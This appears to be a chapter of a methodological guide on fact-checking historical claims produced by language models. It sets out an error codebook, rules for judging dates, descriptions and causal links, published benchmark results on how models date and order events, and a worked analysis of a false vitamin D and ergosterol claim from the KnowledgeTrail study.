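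Even an occurrence error can be subtle. In one of their examples, Nikkei reported that a government had proposed a budget. The budget was real, but the government had not proposed it yet and only expected to.

Iwamoto and colleagues also mention HaluEval 2.0, a 2024 collection with labels for overclaiming and outdated information. Overclaiming is common enough in school history to justify a flag. For example, "Magellan's voyage convinced Europeans that the Earth was round" is an exaggeration, because educated Europeans already accepted this, though the voyage did demonstrate it in practice. A reviewer can mark the claim wrong as written and flag it as an overstatement, so that an editor knows to weaken the sentence instead of deleting it.

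### Rules for borderline cases

The invented book attributed to Elcano has a plausible publication year, 1524. A reviewer could mark the year correct, mark it wrong or not score it. The simplest rule is to record one occurrence error and leave the year unscored, because there was no publication for it to match.

Whether to score the dates of invented events affects published figures. Among 424 events in KnowledgeTrail's timelines, Suh and colleagues counted nine invented events but only eight wrong years, so they must have accepted the year of at least one event that never happened. If date accuracy were calculated over only the 415 real events, these counts alone would place it anywhere from 98.1% to 100%, depending on how many of the wrong years belonged to invented events.

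Claims that give a real event the wrong name need a different rule. Suppose a model writes that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Zaragoza in 1494, and that it drew a line west of the Cape Verde Islands. The two countries did sign a Treaty of Zaragoza, but in 1529, and it concerned the other side of the world. Everything except the name fits the Treaty of Tordesillas. The reviewer should choose the reading that needs the fewest corrections, and so record a description error in the name. The same rule applies if the name is invented but the details clearly identify a real event.

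If the text gives only "the Treaty of Zaragoza in 1494", changing either the name or the year would fix it. In a tie like this, it makes sense to keep the name and record a date error, because students will look the treaty up by name.

A wrong date can also make a false cause look possible. If the Magellan paragraph had dated the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1524, the treaty would seem to follow the expedition's return. The paragraph would then contain both a date error and a relationship error, because correcting the year to 1494 would not remove the false cause. The reviewer can record both errors and flag them as linked, so that anyone counting underlying mistakes can treat them as one.

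This applies only when the text states the order or the cause. The dates in "Magellan died in 1523. Elcano reached Spain in 1522" imply the wrong order, but the text doesn't state one, so it contains one date error. How precise a date must be to count as right is a separate decision for the checking stage.

### One label or several

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 60 models on questions from Chinese university exams and classified a sample of the wrong answers by hand, giving each a single label. If an answer had several faults, the label followed a fixed order of priority: gaps in subject knowledge, misunderstanding the question, faulty reasoning, factual inaccuracy and wrong format.

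Single labels are convenient because the shares add up to 100%. Knowledge gaps made up 47.7% of the failures and misunderstandings 39.8%, leaving 12.5% for the other three labels, including factual inaccuracy. But an answer that contained a false statement and also showed a knowledge gap counted only as a knowledge gap, so more than 12.5% of the wrong answers may have contained false statements. A different order of priority would have produced a different breakdown of the same answers.

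Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave each answer every label that fitted. An answer could be both incomplete and incorrect, and they point out that the two faults need different remedies. The disadvantage is that the label counts add up to more than the number of faulty answers, so readers can't treat them as shares of the total.

Splitting the text into claims first removes most of this conflict. An atomic claim holds one proposition, so it normally needs only one error type, and a response can have as many labels as it has kinds of error. The Magellan paragraph contains all four kinds. Under a fixed priority that ranks occurrence errors first, the results would record only its invented book.

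Suh and colleagues judged each of KnowledgeTrail's relationship paragraphs as accurate or inaccurate. A wrong date or name could make a paragraph inaccurate even if the connection it described was correct, so the nine inaccurate paragraphs may not all contain relationship errors.

### A compact codebook

A written codebook helps reviewers apply the same rules and remember what to look for. In a study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only one of ten scientists noticed false citation details before seeing a checklist, and several more did afterwards. In the codebook below, the reviewer assigns each claim one type before checking it and one verdict after. Flags are optional and can apply to any claim, except the omission flag, which applies to the whole response.

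| Label | Kind | When to use it | Rule for difficult cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | Type | The claim is that an event, work or discovery happened or exists. | If the details identify a real event under a wrong name, use description. |
| Date | Type | The claim gives the time of an event. | If a name and a date don't match and either could be wrong, keep the name and mark the date wrong. |
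| Description | Type | The claim gives who, where, what or how many for one event. | Choose the reading that needs the fewest corrections. |
| Relationship | Type | The claim gives an order, cause, influence or comparison. | Name both events. Don't infer a claim from two dates alone. |
| Correct or wrong | Verdict | The reference source settles the claim. | Judge the claim with all its qualifiers. |
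| Unverifiable | Verdict | The source neither supports nor contradicts the claim. | Don't count it as correct or as wrong. |
| Not judged | Verdict | The claim is a detail of something invented. | Record one occurrence error and leave the detail out of the other rates. |
| Overstatement | Flag | A weaker version of the claim would be true. | Compare it with the original wording, in case the splitting removed a "may". |
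| Wrong source | Flag | The text credits a statement to the wrong person or work. | If the text presents the statement as true, check it as a separate claim. |
| Linked | Flag | One mistake produced two or more wrong claims. | Keep every error and give them the same number. |
| Omission | Flag | The response lacks a point from a list written in advance. | Report it separately from the accuracy rate. |

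## Checking events, dates and descriptions

Once a response has been split into labelled claims, someone has to look up each one. They first check whether the event happened, because there is little point in checking the details of an event that never happened.

### Searching for an event

The checker first searches for the exact name in a source that lists things of that kind, such as a library catalogue for a book. The checker then confirms that any result matches the whole name, since part of it may belong to something real. *Please* (DeLong, 2026) describes a chatbot that listed the "second volume" of a fantasy series when no such book exists. A search for the series would presumably return many pages, but none about that volume.

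If a search for the exact name finds nothing, the checker can look for near matches by dropping the subtitle, trying other spellings and translations, and searching for the people, place and year without the name. KnowledgeTrail's invented book, *Disability Theory: From Margin to Mainstream* (2002), has several near matches. Tobin Siebers published *Disability Theory* in 2008, and bell hooks published *Feminist Theory: From Margin to Center* in 1984. A collection called *Disability/Postmodernity: Embodying Disability Theory* appeared in 2002.

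The near matches help the checker decide whether the model misnamed a real event or invented one. If one real event fits everything except the name, the mistake counts as a description error under the codebook. If no real event fits, the model invented it. Invention is the best explanation for the disability book, because each real title matches only part of it. GPT-4 may have blended those titles, but the checker doesn't need to know how the error arose.

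The remaining possibility is that the model has merged two events. Suppose a lesson describes "the Treaty of Paris of 1783, in which Britain recognised American independence and gained Canada from France". France gave up Canada in an earlier Treaty of Paris, in 1763. Most of the details fit the later treaty, so the checker can accept that the 1783 treaty happened and mark the statement about Canada as a description error. If the details fitted both treaties equally well, it would be fairer to mark an occurrence error, since no single event matched the description.

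### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weaker evidence that a claim is false than a contradiction is. Sony launched PlayStation VR in 2016, so a claim that it launched in 2020 is false. But a search can fail either because the event was invented or because the source doesn't include it.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 timeline entries are invented and that a search finds 95% of the real ones. The search will miss 49 of the 980 real events. Of the 69 entries with no result, only 20, or 29%, are invented. If the search found 99.9% of real events, it would miss about one, and nearly every entry without a result would be invented.

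Frog in Well's *Hallucination Check*, a post on a history blog, describes a search for events missing from a timeline transcribed from scanned volumes. The blogger used software to match the timeline's entries with the events on the original pages. Most of the apparent gaps were false alarms, typically because scanning errors had garbled an entry too badly for the software to match it. Only six events were actually missing.

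The value of a failed search therefore depends on how complete the source is. Library catalogues cover academic books from 2002 so well that a title missing from all of them almost certainly doesn't exist, but a real rural uprising in a poorly documented kingdom may be missing from every source available. *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder, 2026) describes a project that used language models to collect assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings from 571 past societies, and people then had to check the output. For events like these, "unverifiable" will often be the right verdict. A verdict of "wrong" requires either a contradiction or a failed search in a source that would almost certainly list the event, and the checker should note which sources they searched.

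### Rules for dates

A checker should judge a date at the precision the text gives. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) asked two chatbots with web search to check a table of 50 events and told them not to reject a date just because it lacked a month or day. For the first Moon landing, "1969" and "the 1960s" are both correct, but "20 July 1968" is wrong even though the day and month are right. For an approximate date such as "about 1450", the checker needs to choose a margin, perhaps five or ten years, before looking at the answers.

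Many events last for years, so the checker also has to decide which year counts. Wang and Dong's table had separate columns for the start, the end and the whole span. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) specifies the choice in its question, which asks in what year an event occurred (or began). KnowledgeTrail's instructions didn't specify which year to use, and GPT-4 dated the American Civil War by its start (1861) and the construction of the Colosseum by its end (80). A checker who decides case by case can easily accept whichever year the model gave.

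These rules cover most cases:

- If the entry names a stage, such as a launch, a signing or a completion, use the year of that stage. Otherwise use the year the event began.
- For an invention, use the year of the first working version. Use the patent's year only if the text mentions the patent. Thomas Edison built the phonograph in 1877 and received the patent in 1878.
- For a discovery, use the year someone first identified the thing, even if its importance became clear later.
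- Accept a date in either the old or the new calendar, but convert both dates before comparing two events. George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar then in use in Virginia and on 22 February 1732 by the present one, so even the year can change.
- If historians disagree about a date, write down the range they propose and accept any year within it. If the text presents a disputed date as settled, add the overstatement flag.

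Here they are applied to some entries from KnowledgeTrail's timelines:

| Timeline entry | What happened when | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch of PlayStation VR (2020) | Sony launched it in 2016. | Wrong by 4 years |
| Invention of Quantum Mechanics (1885) | Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger developed the full theory in 1925–26. | Wrong by at least 15 years |
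| Vietnam War (1955) | Proposed starting years run from 1954 to 1965. | Correct |
| Détente (1971) | Proposed starting years for this easing of the Cold War run from about 1967 to 1972. | Correct |
| Construction of the Colosseum (80) | Work began around 70 to 72, and the building opened in 80. | Wrong by 8 to 10 years |

The first two entries are wrong under any rule. The quantum mechanics entry comes from a sample timeline that Suh and colleagues print without comment, and the same timeline puts Planck's quantum theory in 1900, fifteen years after the supposed invention of quantum mechanics. Checking a timeline for contradictions is quick and can catch errors like this before anyone consults a reference book. The other verdicts depend on the rules. A checker who dated détente from the Moscow summit of 1972 would reject 1971, and one who dated buildings by their completion would accept the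 Colosseum entry.

The discovery rule matters for an event that surprised a KnowledgeTrail participant with a research background in mycology. The timeline dated the discovery of ergosterol, a substance found in fungi, to 1928, but the French chemist Charles Tanret had isolated it in 1889. The later year may come from Adolf Windaus's 1928 Nobel Prize for work on sterols and vitamins. Suh and colleagues counted eight wrong years but printed only one, so it is unclear whether this is among the eight.

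Subtracting a BC date written as a negative number from an AD date overstates the gap by one year, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1. On a KnowledgeTrail timeline, Julius Caesar's death is −44 and Augustus's is 14. Subtracting gives 58 years, but the real gap is 57.

### Scoring wrong dates

A reviewer can count only exact years as correct, allow a margin, or measure how far off each answer is. These five invented answers show how much the choice matters:

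| Event | Correct year | Answer | Error in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French Revolution begins | 1789 | 1789 | 0 |
| First Moon landing | 1969 | 1969 | 0 |
| Suez Canal opens | 1869 | 1870 | 1 |
| First modern Olympic Games | 1896 | 1900 | 4 |
| Battle of Hastings | 1066 | 1366 | 300 |

Exact matching gives a score of 40% on the five dates. Allowing an error of one year raises the score to 60%, and allowing five years raises it to 80%. The mean error is 61 years, which is not close to the error in any single answer, because the Hastings date accounts for 300 of the 305 years of total error. The median error is one year.

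Exact matching is the easiest to reproduce, but it treats the Suez and Hastings answers as equally bad. Allowing a margin of error can be too generous. A five-year margin is trivial for a Bronze Age battle, but it would accept 1919 as the start of the First World War, after the fighting had ended. *Seeing Time* (2026) uses the mean error for a task on dating news, but in a timeline that runs from ancient Rome to virtual reality, one large error can dominate the mean. For teaching material, it is probably best to report the exact-match rate, the median error and a list of the worst errors.

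### How well models date and order events

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took events between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia's pages on individual years and removed any whose description contained a year. They asked six models to date 3,000 events at each level of precision, including year and day. GPT-4 did best, giving the right year for 77.0% and the right day for 56.3%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 52.8% and 13.0%, and its worst answer was more than 300 years off. The researchers wrote their own matching software because standard scoring methods didn't reliably match "11-11-1995" with "11th of November 1995".

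GPT-4's 77.0% is far below the 98.1% that KnowledgeTrail reported for the years in its timelines, which GPT-4 also wrote. The two studies may have used different versions of the model and different standards of checking. But the most likely reason is that GPT-4 chose its own events in KnowledgeTrail, while Wallat and colleagues chose the events for it. A teacher who asks for the dates of particular events on a syllabus is closer to the situation in Wallat and colleagues' study.

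Wallat and colleagues also gave the models 3,000 pairs of events and asked whether one happened before the other, so guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4 scored 53.5% when both events fell in the same year and 86.6% when they were a century apart. 86.6% is surprisingly low for a model that could usually name the exact year. Some other models have identical scores at several time gaps, which looks like a mistake in the published results, so those models' ordering figures are best ignored.

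This comparison can't show that a model knew both dates in a pair it got wrong. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested that directly. They first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only those it dated correctly, with one event for each year of the 20th century. They then gave it shuffled lists to put in order, 20 lists of each length:

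| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of events in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.88 means that 94% of pairs are right, so a typical list of ten events has about three of its 45 pairs reversed. GPT-4.1 got the broad sequence right but nearly always put at least one event out of order. Spreading the events over centuries raised the share of perfect ten-event lists only slightly, to 20%.

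A model can give the correct date for each event when asked and still put the events in the wrong order. Answering a question about one date only requires producing that date, while sorting a list requires finding every date and comparing them all. If the model starts writing the sorted list immediately, it may never produce the dates, and other patterns can determine the order.

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) gives the example of a baggage allowance for airline crew that rose from 100 to 300 dollars and was later cut to 150. Without the dated documents, all nine models put the amounts in order from smallest to largest, as though the allowance had only gone up. With the documents, eight of the nine got the order right.

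A model may also misjudge the order of events when a passage presents them out of sequence. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6-Luna's accuracy on before-and-after pairs fell from 43.6% to 28.2% when the later event appeared first in the story. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the distance between sentences and the type of relation.

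Models do much better at chronological ordering when they work through the problem before answering. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked several models to sort lists of 2 to 43 US presidents chronologically. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking made no mistakes at any list length. At minimal effort, GPT-5 sorted fewer lists perfectly as the lists grew longer, much like GPT-4.1. In one reasoning trace, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms in office before sorting the names. However, presidents are an unusually easy case because the full list appears in order in many texts.

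Reasoning helps less on harder problems. Wang and Dong wrote 600 puzzles that combine a historical event with calendar clues, such as the month or day of the week, and asked models to find every date that fitted. GPT-5 solved 55.3% without web search. It solved 84.7% when the puzzles stated the relevant dates, so much of the difficulty lay in recalling the facts while working on the puzzle.

Newer models do very well on school history overall. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models three years of Poland's school-leaving history exams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The exam papers and official answers were already online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

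Even so, two of the three questions on which the models did worst were about chronological order. One asked which of three documents came first. The models recognised the documents, but only three of the eight consistently put the right one first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, scored zero in all three attempts. The other question asked which of two chronicle extracts described later events. Six models failed it every time, apparently because they inferred the order from the extracts' contents and ignored who had written them and when.

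A checker should therefore work out the order of events from dates they have verified, and compare it with any order the text states. KnowledgeTrail's canvas is less likely to put events in the wrong order than the paragraphs GPT-4 writes about them, because the software places each event by its year. Events with the right years will appear in the right order, except possibly those in the same year.

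### Checking descriptions

A description can be wrong in more ways than a date. It helps to go through the same parts each time:

- People: check that the text names the right person and gives them the right role. Two people may share a name, and one person may get the credit for a group's work.
- Place: allow for borders and names that have changed. Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg, which was then in Prussia and is now in Russia, so "born in Germany" needs a rule.
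- Quantity: check the number, the unit and what is being counted. For disputed figures, use a range, as with dates. Estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million.
- Sequence: check the order of stages within the event. Magellan's ships did reach the Spice Islands, but only after his death, so a text that has him landing there is wrong.
- Superlatives: for "first", "largest" or "only", look for a counterexample.

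Superlatives take the most work to check, because confirming that something happened doesn't show that nothing like it happened earlier. Their exact wording also matters. In 1980, Vigdís Finnbogadóttir of Iceland became the first woman elected by voters as president of a country. Without the word "elected", the claim would be false, because Isabel Perón of Argentina had become the first woman in the modern era to hold the title of president of a country in 1974, when she succeeded her husband after his death.

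In KnowledgeTrail, one participant, a researcher in augmented reality, was told that Tom Caudell, a Boeing engineer, had developed the first augmented-reality system in 1990 and coined the term. Caudell did work at Boeing, and most histories credit him with the term. But in 1968 Ivan Sutherland demonstrated a headset that overlaid computer graphics on the wearer's view, and many accounts of augmented reality start there. Calling Caudell's system the first is therefore wrong, or at least requires a narrower definition.

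Suh and colleagues present this as a discovery by an expert user. They don't say whether the claim came from one of the 48 descriptions, all of which they judged accurate. Either way, the expert accepted it, so a check of descriptions should include a search for words such as "first".

### Attested and inferred facts

Historians often have no direct evidence for part of a description and infer it from something else. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, published by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues in 2024, tests whether models can distinguish what is inferred from what is directly evidenced. Its data come from Seshat, a database that historians and archaeologists have built up since 2011, and include about 36,000 data points on some 600 past societies. Each question asks whether a feature, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred present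 or inferred absent in a given society and period.

The researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's scores for the four possible answers, so a model can't do well by repeating the most common one. "Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model that always chose it would get 47% by ordinary accuracy but only 25% by balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 46.0%. GPT-4o led with 63.2% when the test included only questions whose right answer was "present" or "absent", where guessing would get 50%.

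The four-choice score is a strict test of what students would learn, because a model that answers "present" when the key has "inferred present" gets no credit, even though the feature probably did exist. The key may also contain errors. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the data points, and based on past experience, the team expected further review to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

The 46.0% shows what models could do in 2024, and no scores for current models seem to be available. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the benchmark, *HiST-LLM*, shows a top score of about 53%, but this is ordinary accuracy, and always answering "present" would score almost as high. That score also belongs to a 2024 model, Llama 3.1 70B. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 review, found that nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks.

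*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark that tests historical reasoning in greater detail. It has 400 questions based on China's imperial examinations and 10,891 marking criteria, or about 27 per question, which is more than most schools could apply when marking worksheets.

Seshat's distinction between attested and inferred facts is easier to borrow. When a source supports a description, the checker can note whether the source relies on direct evidence or on inference. If a lesson states as fact that a kingdom had professional soldiers, but historians only infer this, the claim is correct but should get the overstatement flag. Adding "probably" would fix the sentence.

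## Checking relationship claims and explaining their lower accuracy

To check a relationship claim, a reviewer needs the verified events and dates, plus separate evidence of the connection. A chronology that lists two treaties shows which came first, but it may not show whether one led to the other. Relationship paragraphs were the least accurate part of KnowledgeTrail's output, with 52 of 61 correct, compared with 415 of 424 events. The gap may come partly from the claims themselves and partly from how Suh and colleagues counted them.

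### Six kinds of connection

"In the same era as" is a much weaker statement than "caused", and it needs much weaker evidence. It helps to label the kind of connection before looking anything up:

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | The Marshall Plan came before the Korean War. | Verified dates, precise enough to separate the two events |
| Cause | The attack on Pearl Harbor led the United States to declare war on Japan. | The right order, and a source that explains how the first event brought about the second |
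| Influence | The Declaration of Independence inspired the wording of the Seneca Falls declaration of 1848. | A quotation, borrowed wording, a letter or some other sign that the later people knew the earlier work |
| Enabling condition | Draining Nero's artificial lake freed the site for the Colosseum. | A source showing that the second event depended on the first |
| Comparison | The Second World War killed more people than the First. | Figures for both events on the same measure |
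| Shared context | Columbus's first voyage and the founding of Jamestown were both part of European expansion. | A definition of the context that covers both events |

A claim that one event came before another can be ambiguous when the events lasted for years. "The Renaissance came before the Age of Exploration" is true of the starting dates, but the two periods then overlapped for well over a century. A checker should rewrite such a claim as "began before" and judge that. *HistoryBankQA* (Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta, 2025), a test built from a database of more than ten million dated events, has separate questions on which of two periods started first, which ended last, whether one contained the other and how long they overlapped.

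Causes and enabling conditions are easy to confuse. Peace under Vespasian made a huge building project possible, but it didn't oblige anyone to build an amphitheatre. If the text uses "made possible" or "paved the way for", the checker only needs evidence that the later event depended on the earlier one, whereas "led to" requires further evidence.

Influence requires some form of contact. One KnowledgeTrail participant noticed that Einstein's relativity and Freud's psychoanalysis appeared at about the same time, and added, "Surely, the two must have read the others' work". The dates don't show that, and the letters Einstein and Freud exchanged about war in 1932 came decades after both theories appeared. Suh and colleagues warn that people may read closeness on a timeline as a sign of cause.

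Claims of shared context are so weak that they are hard to get wrong. In a sample paragraph published by Suh and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that Balboa's discovery of the Pacific "symbolized the exploration of new territories", which gives a checker almost nothing to test. In the same paragraph, it wrote that Columbus's first voyage marked the beginning of the Age of Discovery. A checker can test that claim and should question it, because Portuguese ships had been exploring the African coast for decades by then. A model could score well on relationships by writing mostly vague claims like the one about Balboa, so it's useful to report how many of the claims were about causes.

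### A checking sequence

The cheapest checks should come first:

1. Confirm that both events happened. If the model invented one, record the occurrence error and leave the link unjudged, as the codebook does for any other detail of an invented event.
2. Compare the dates. A cause has to begin before its effect. Use dates that someone has verified, never the ones in the text. If both events fall in the same year, look up the month or the day.
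3. Find a source that states the link. It has to connect these two events, in this direction. A page that merely mentions both is not enough.
4. Compare the strength of the wording. If historians call something one of several causes and the text calls it the cause, mark the claim wrong as written and add the overstatement flag.

A language model can probably help with the second step. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked models to label statements about US presidents as chronologically possible or impossible, accuracy stayed above 90% regardless of how many statements they supplied at once. Accuracy was lower when a statement depended on the overlapping lifetimes of several people.

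The third step is the slowest, and software often skips it. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) point out that a wrong cause-and-effect link is a common reason to reject a claim, but that current automated checkers have no dedicated test for one. Their method extracts the relations between events from both the claim and the evidence, then applies rules to find contradictions. *VeriFact* (2025) addresses an earlier stage of the problem. When a passage connects two events, it instructs a language model to write the missing order or cause as a short extra claim, so that the link is checked with the other claims.

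Neither remedy helps much when no sentence states the link. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had GPT-4o mini write them up as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, the outing comes first and appears to provoke the violence, although each statement is still true on its own.

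Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers scored the honest summaries higher than the shuffled ones. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect checker would score 100. FActScore, which checks atomic claims one by one, scored 50.5. The language model used in FActScore scored 64.2 when it compared whole texts instead, which is still poor. A checker that also verified the order of events beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

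The same problem can arise in school history, as in "Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914. German troops marched into Belgium." Both sentences are true, but a student would conclude that the invasion was a response to the declaration. The invasion had begun that morning, before the declaration, and was Britain's stated reason for going to war. Under the codebook, this is not an error, because the text states no order. After checking the separate claims, a reviewer should therefore reread the whole paragraph and note any misleading sequence for the editor.

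### Vitamin D and ergosterol

Suh and colleagues present one of KnowledgeTrail's false connections as a success. The participant with the mycology background, whose timeline misdated ergosterol, used the tool to relate two events. Suh and colleagues write that the participant was pleasantly surprised to learn that "Discovery of Vitamin D (1922) led to the Discovery of Ergosterol (1928)".

Both discoveries happened, so the claim passes the first step. Wolf (2004), in *The Discovery of Vitamin D*, describes how Elmer McCollum's group treated cod-liver oil with heat and air until it no longer supplied vitamin A. The oil still cured rickets in rats, so in 1922 the group concluded that it contained a second factor. They called it vitamin D because A, B and C were taken. Ergosterol, a relative of cholesterol, is the main sterol of fungi.

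The claim fails the second step because the correct year for ergosterol is 1889, according to *Antioxidant Properties of Ergosterol and Its Role in Yeast Resistance to Oxidation* (Dupont, Fleurat-Lessard and colleagues, 2021). Vitamin D was named 33 years later, in 1922. A checker who trusted the timeline's dates would have missed the error, because 1922 comes before 1928.

A hurried search for a source could seem to confirm the claim, because the two substances are connected. The Nobel Foundation's page *Adolf Windaus* credits the German chemist with showing that vitamin D forms from ergosterol under ultraviolet light, which is a different link from the one claimed.

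Wolf gives roughly this account. In 1924, three laboratories found that ultraviolet light could make food and other material able to cure rickets. Chemists first thought the light was changing cholesterol. In 1926, Otto Rosenheim and T. A. Webster in London purified cholesterol more thoroughly and found that it no longer worked, so the active substance had to be an impurity, present at about one part in 2,000. Windaus and Alfred Hess tested 30 sterol preparations from plant sources. Ergosterol, whose ultraviolet spectrum matched that of the impurity, became highly active under ultraviolet light. Rosenheim and Webster reached the same conclusion at the same time.

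Vitamin D research, then, led to the discovery of ergosterol's role. Even that corrected claim would be a little too strong if it credited vitamin D research alone, because research on sunlight and rickets also contributed. Holick (2023), in *The One-Hundred-Year Anniversary of the Discovery of the Sunshine Vitamin D3*, traces that work back to 1822. An accurate sentence would be: "Research on vitamin D and ultraviolet light led chemists in 1926–27 to recognise that light turns ergosterol, a substance they had known since 1889, into vitamin D."

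The age of the source matters too. In the *Award ceremony speech* for Windaus's Nobel Prize, Söderbaum (1928) considered it proved that ergosterol, or a sterol with the same effects, was the "mother substance" of vitamin D. But ergosterol does not occur in animals. In 1937, Windaus and a colleague found a different sterol in pig skin, which is the one that sunlight converts to vitamin D in human skin. A lesson based only on the speech would mislead students about how their bodies make the vitamin.

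Under the codebook, the claim contains a date error and a relationship error, and a flag links them. Suh and colleagues print only one of their nine inaccurate relationship paragraphs, so it is unclear whether this claim comes from one of the other eight. The model's paragraph may have been more carefully worded than the summary. If it wasn't, and the checkers accepted it, the true count of accurate paragraphs was below 52.

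### Many claims, one verdict

Suh and colleagues gave each relationship paragraph a single verdict, so one false claim was presumably enough to make it inaccurate. If a paragraph contains k claims, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the chance that the whole paragraph is correct is p to the power k:

| Claims in the paragraph | Paragraph correct, at 98% per claim | Paragraph correct, at 99.5% per claim |
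| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 92% | 98% |
| 8 | 85% | 96% |
| 15 | 74% | 93% |

The individual claims in KnowledgeTrail's relationship paragraphs could have been just as accurate as the events on its timeline. If a paragraph makes eight claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all eight are correct is about 85%, which matches the result of 52 out of 61. Eight claims is realistic because each paragraph related the events in one batch to each other, and a batch held four to eight events.

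The formula assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster, more paragraphs contain none, so paragraphs would need more than eight claims, or less accurate ones, for the rate to fall to 85%.

GPT-4.1 shows the same effect when it sorts events by date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman found that it put about 94% of pairs in the right order whether a list had five events (10 pairs) or ten (45 pairs), but the share of perfectly ordered lists fell from 45% to 10%. If errors were independent, the expected shares would be 54% and 6%. The match is partly luck, since they used only 20 lists of each length and the pairs within a list are not independent.

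Something similar happens even when a model is given all the facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models one to nine facts and asked for a sentence or two expressing them. Faithfulness scores generally fell as the number of facts rose.

KnowledgeTrail's descriptions are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The tool's instructions allowed up to 3,000 characters for a description and specified only "a short paragraph" on relationships, so a description probably contained at least as many claims as a relationship paragraph. Yet all 48 descriptions passed. If each had an 85% chance of being free of errors, the chance of all 48 passing would be 0.85^48, or about 1 in 2,400. If each description made 15 claims, and each claim had a 98% chance of being correct, it would be about 1 in 2 million.

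Clustering makes a run with no errors more likely, but probably not by enough to explain this one. There were four descriptions per participant on average. If the correlation within each participant's set were 0.2, the 48 descriptions would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the chance of finding no errors would rise from 1 in 2,400 to roughly 1 in 130.

So either the descriptions were more accurate claim by claim, or the checkers were less strict with them. To have even a 50% chance of producing 48 error-free descriptions with eight claims each, GPT-4 would have needed to get about 99.8% of claims right. This is possible, because in a description it could leave out details it was likely to get wrong, such as a year, while the timeline format required a year. But checkers may also be more lenient with long texts, and Suh and colleagues describe no safeguard against this.

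If the checking was lenient, the number of claims per paragraph could still explain the whole gap. If the descriptions really were that accurate, claims about relationships must be harder for the model than claims about single events. Splitting both sets of paragraphs into atomic claims and checking them against the same sources would settle the question, and with 109 paragraphs this would be manageable.

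### Errors carried over from the events

A link between two events can only be true if both events happened. In KnowledgeTrail, 97.9% of events were real (415 of 424), so the chance that both events in a pair are real is about 96%. For a paragraph that relates eight events, the chance that all of them are real is about 84%. Invented events alone could therefore produce a gap of the observed size if they were spread evenly and the checkers rejected every paragraph that mentioned one.

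This explanation uses the same arithmetic as the earlier one, applied to claims that something exists, so the two overlap and their effects shouldn't be added together. The invented events may also have been concentrated in a few sessions, in which case they would have affected fewer paragraphs.

Wrong dates lead to wrong relationship claims less often. Dating the launch of PlayStation VR to 2020 instead of 2016 only changes its order relative to events between those years. A larger error can produce a false relationship, such as the claim that the discovery of vitamin D led to that of ergosterol. That claim could not have been made if ergosterol had been correctly dated to 1889, before vitamin D was discovered.

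Suh and colleagues print only one relationship error, about the First Peloponnesian War and the Parthenon, and it involves no invented event. They don't publish the other eight inaccurate paragraphs, so readers can't tell how many merely repeated a mistake from the timeline. The codebook doesn't count a link to an invented event as a relationship error, so a reviewer who followed the codebook might report a smaller gap in accuracy from the same text.

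### Pairs that few people have written about

A model's training data may include thousands of accounts of two famous events but very few that discuss them together. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of events. Eight events form 28 pairs, and the roughly 35 events that an average KnowledgeTrail participant generated form 595. Historians have written about only a fraction of these pairs, and many of the others have no connection.

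This probably makes a difference, since models are less accurate on rare topics in general, but the evidence is indirect. A proper test would compare pairs of events that writers often discuss together with equally famous pairs that they rarely do. None of the experiments described here does that.

The false claim about vitamin D and ergosterol is also a partial counterexample, because writers often mention the two together. That strong association may even have encouraged the mistake, since a model could easily learn that the two discoveries are related without learning which came first.

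### Questions that assume a connection

For relationship paragraphs, KnowledgeTrail instructs the model to explain how the selected events relate to each other, without mentioning that they might be unrelated. Its instruction for generating events goes further and specifies events that "helped to directly support" the topic, so a causal assumption is present before anyone clicks the relationship button.

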